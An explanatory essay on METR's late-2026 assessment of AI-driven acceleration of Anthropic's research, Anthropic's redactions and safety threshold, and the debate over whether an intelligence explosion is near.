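METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, relied much less on what employees thought. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it.

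About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on these questions from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models, records of the computing power Anthropic used for training, and data on the efficiency of its algorithms and the size of its staff. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

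METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). It is therefore much more independent than Anthropic's own raters, but it depended on Anthropic for the data and for permission to publish them.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

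| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku report because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these finished training between July and October. They come at the end of the series, where each point has the most influence on the slope, and outsiders can't test them.

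The drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year while the industry gained 14, and that Anthropic now gains 19. Its current rate would be 1.9 times its own earlier rate but only about 1.4 times the industry's earlier rate. Part of Anthropic's acceleration would then be catching up with the industry. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

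The estimate also covers only tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can grade. METR has warned that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Another possible explanation was that Anthropic had trained bigger models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that this caused the jump in ability with Mythos Preview in spring 2026, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. METR, which could check the private records, said it was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster.

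Other causes are still possible, such as better ideas from people or better training data. METR thought that such causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On these figures, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

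If AI doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the private version, estimated how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute one unit a year, the total was two. Doubling the total to four, with computing power still contributing one, requires three units from algorithms.
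2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments is unchanged, tripling the output requires 3^2 = 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing. Cotra therefore settled on about ten times.

She observed that this tenfold figure was surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that employees reported in polls. But METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, and the tenfold figure depends heavily on her assumptions. If AI made progress only 1.7 times as fast, the same method would give about six times as much labour at the second step.

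The method fails entirely if labour is a poor substitute for experiments, because even unlimited labour might then only double output instead of tripling it. If METR is right about the size and cause of the speed-up, either extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power fairly well, or Anthropic's researchers also got much more computing power for their experiments.

### What Anthropic removed

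METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed parts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks and, as Cotra notes, its reasons for thinking AI was the main cause. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR admitted that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that its staff were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

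Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that saying exactly what drives the speed-up would be "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His concern is reasonable, and few outside reviewers have seen so much of a company's private data. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors tend to like fast progress.

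Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

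Anthropic uses the factor of two as a threshold in its safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried little risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, still found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. This is consistent with METR's finding that progress from all causes had roughly doubled, since METR's guess about AI's share implies a factor of about 1.7 from AI alone. METR also had data on models that finished training after the system card appeared. The two estimates are close, and both are too uncertain to place confidently above or below twofold.

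Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on how one reads it. Cotra says the policy requires overall progress to reach twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI research as a plausible cause. On that reading, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Someone who required AI alone to double the pace would say it has not. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

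### A public index that hasn't bent

Epoch AI's public index shows no such doubling over the same year. According to a September 2026 update, the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

Both results can be right. The public index follows whichever company is ahead, so a company catching up can double its pace without changing the index's slope. The public index also leaves out unreleased models, and the two indices may combine different tests.

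Averages can also mislead in the other direction, because average growth can rise even when no company grows any faster. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total.

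The public index did accelerate earlier. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code at that time, so the speedup must have come mainly from something else. The pace of progress has therefore nearly doubled at least once without AI doing much of the research, which is a good reason to be cautious about METR's 80%.

### Harder ideas and human help

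The writer Ramez Naam used the steady trend as evidence in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. He also argued that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that each gain in ability produces a smaller increase in the pace of research, so faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. In a follow-up, he argued that large groups of AI agents working together are less effective than many people believe.

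METR's assessment, which appeared after Naam's September post, weakens his claim that there was no sign of acceleration. It doesn't refute the rest of his argument, because METR was told that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people rather than from AI working alone.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agreed that AI progress had accelerated, but found that each unit of progress also required more research spending than before. They fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because AI's ability to find ideas could still improve faster than ideas get harder to find.

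### Patel's comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will win that race soon. In passages that Noahpinion quotes, he points out that AI systems could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, yet by autumn 2026, in his account, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that in every field where a computer can check the answers and AI systems can practise thousands of times, AI has overtaken the best people within a few years. He thinks AI research is such a field because much of it is persistently trying ideas and combining those that others have overlooked.

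Patel adds that an automated researcher would work about ten times as fast as a person and never stop. Working all 168 hours of the week instead of a person's 40 or so, it would do about 42 times as much, close to his figure of 50. In November he predicted that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers in a couple of months.

His comparison is strongest for work such as making a program run faster, where a computer can check the result in seconds. It is weaker for new training methods. Checking a written proof takes little work, but testing a training method means training a model, and thinking 42 times as much doesn't shorten a month-long training run.

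A small experiment also suggests that AI lacks some skills needed for research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Salvaggio writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the agents kept following approaches that had clearly failed and made poor use of feedback. He argues that training on checkable answers makes models better only at checkable tasks, which don't include choosing a research question.

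Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models. But the result fits Anthropic's description of Claude as good at running experiments and weaker at choosing goals. If that weakness lasts, human judgement could become the bottleneck in AI research.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback from AI to AI research was "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Their calculation, which they called back-of-the-envelope, relied on reports of how much AI had helped engineers. METR's finding two months later concerns a different question, so it does not overturn their judgement.

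Cunningham and colleagues asked what would happen if outside inputs such as staff and chips stopped growing, whereas METR measured a company whose inputs were still growing. METR ruled out a faster rise in training compute, but compute kept rising by a large amount each year. AI could double the pace of progress while that growth continues, and progress could still slow down if the growth ended.

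METR's result suggests that the loop has become stronger. If AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, its effect is much larger than most researchers expected a year earlier. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It wasn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information. Cotra calculated that extrapolating the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year, but she called this extrapolation naive. It assumes that AI's help will keep growing faster than ideas get harder to find, which one year of faster progress can't establish.

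### Smith's case for a different debate

In November, Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion that the dispute over an intelligence explosion is interesting but not very useful. He reasons that if AI can cause an explosion once it reaches some level of ability, it will eventually reach that level. Halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. He also thinks AI safety research would fall behind as soon as an explosion began.

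A delay of two to five years could be valuable if people used it to prepare. Smith also assumes that ability alone decides whether an explosion happens. In the models of self-improvement, the supply of chips also matters, so governments might keep self-improvement from sustaining itself by limiting the computing power available for experiments, even as AI systems improved.

Smith's other argument is harder to answer. In about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving, by Patel's account, a famous open problem, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If steady progress continues at this rate, Smith expects AI to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years. The world would then change enormously whichever side is right, though the dispute would still matter for deciding how quickly to prepare.

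He also doubts that steady improvement in AI would lead to equally steady economic change. A technology often makes little difference to an industry until it is good enough to be worth adopting, and then productivity rises quickly for a while. Studies of electric power and computer-controlled machines found this pattern. An AI system that makes a serious mistake in one task out of ten may be useless to an accountant, while one that makes a mistake in one out of a thousand could do much of the firm's work. Even if an index of AI capability rose steadily between those two points, the accountant would notice almost nothing until the firm adopted the technology.
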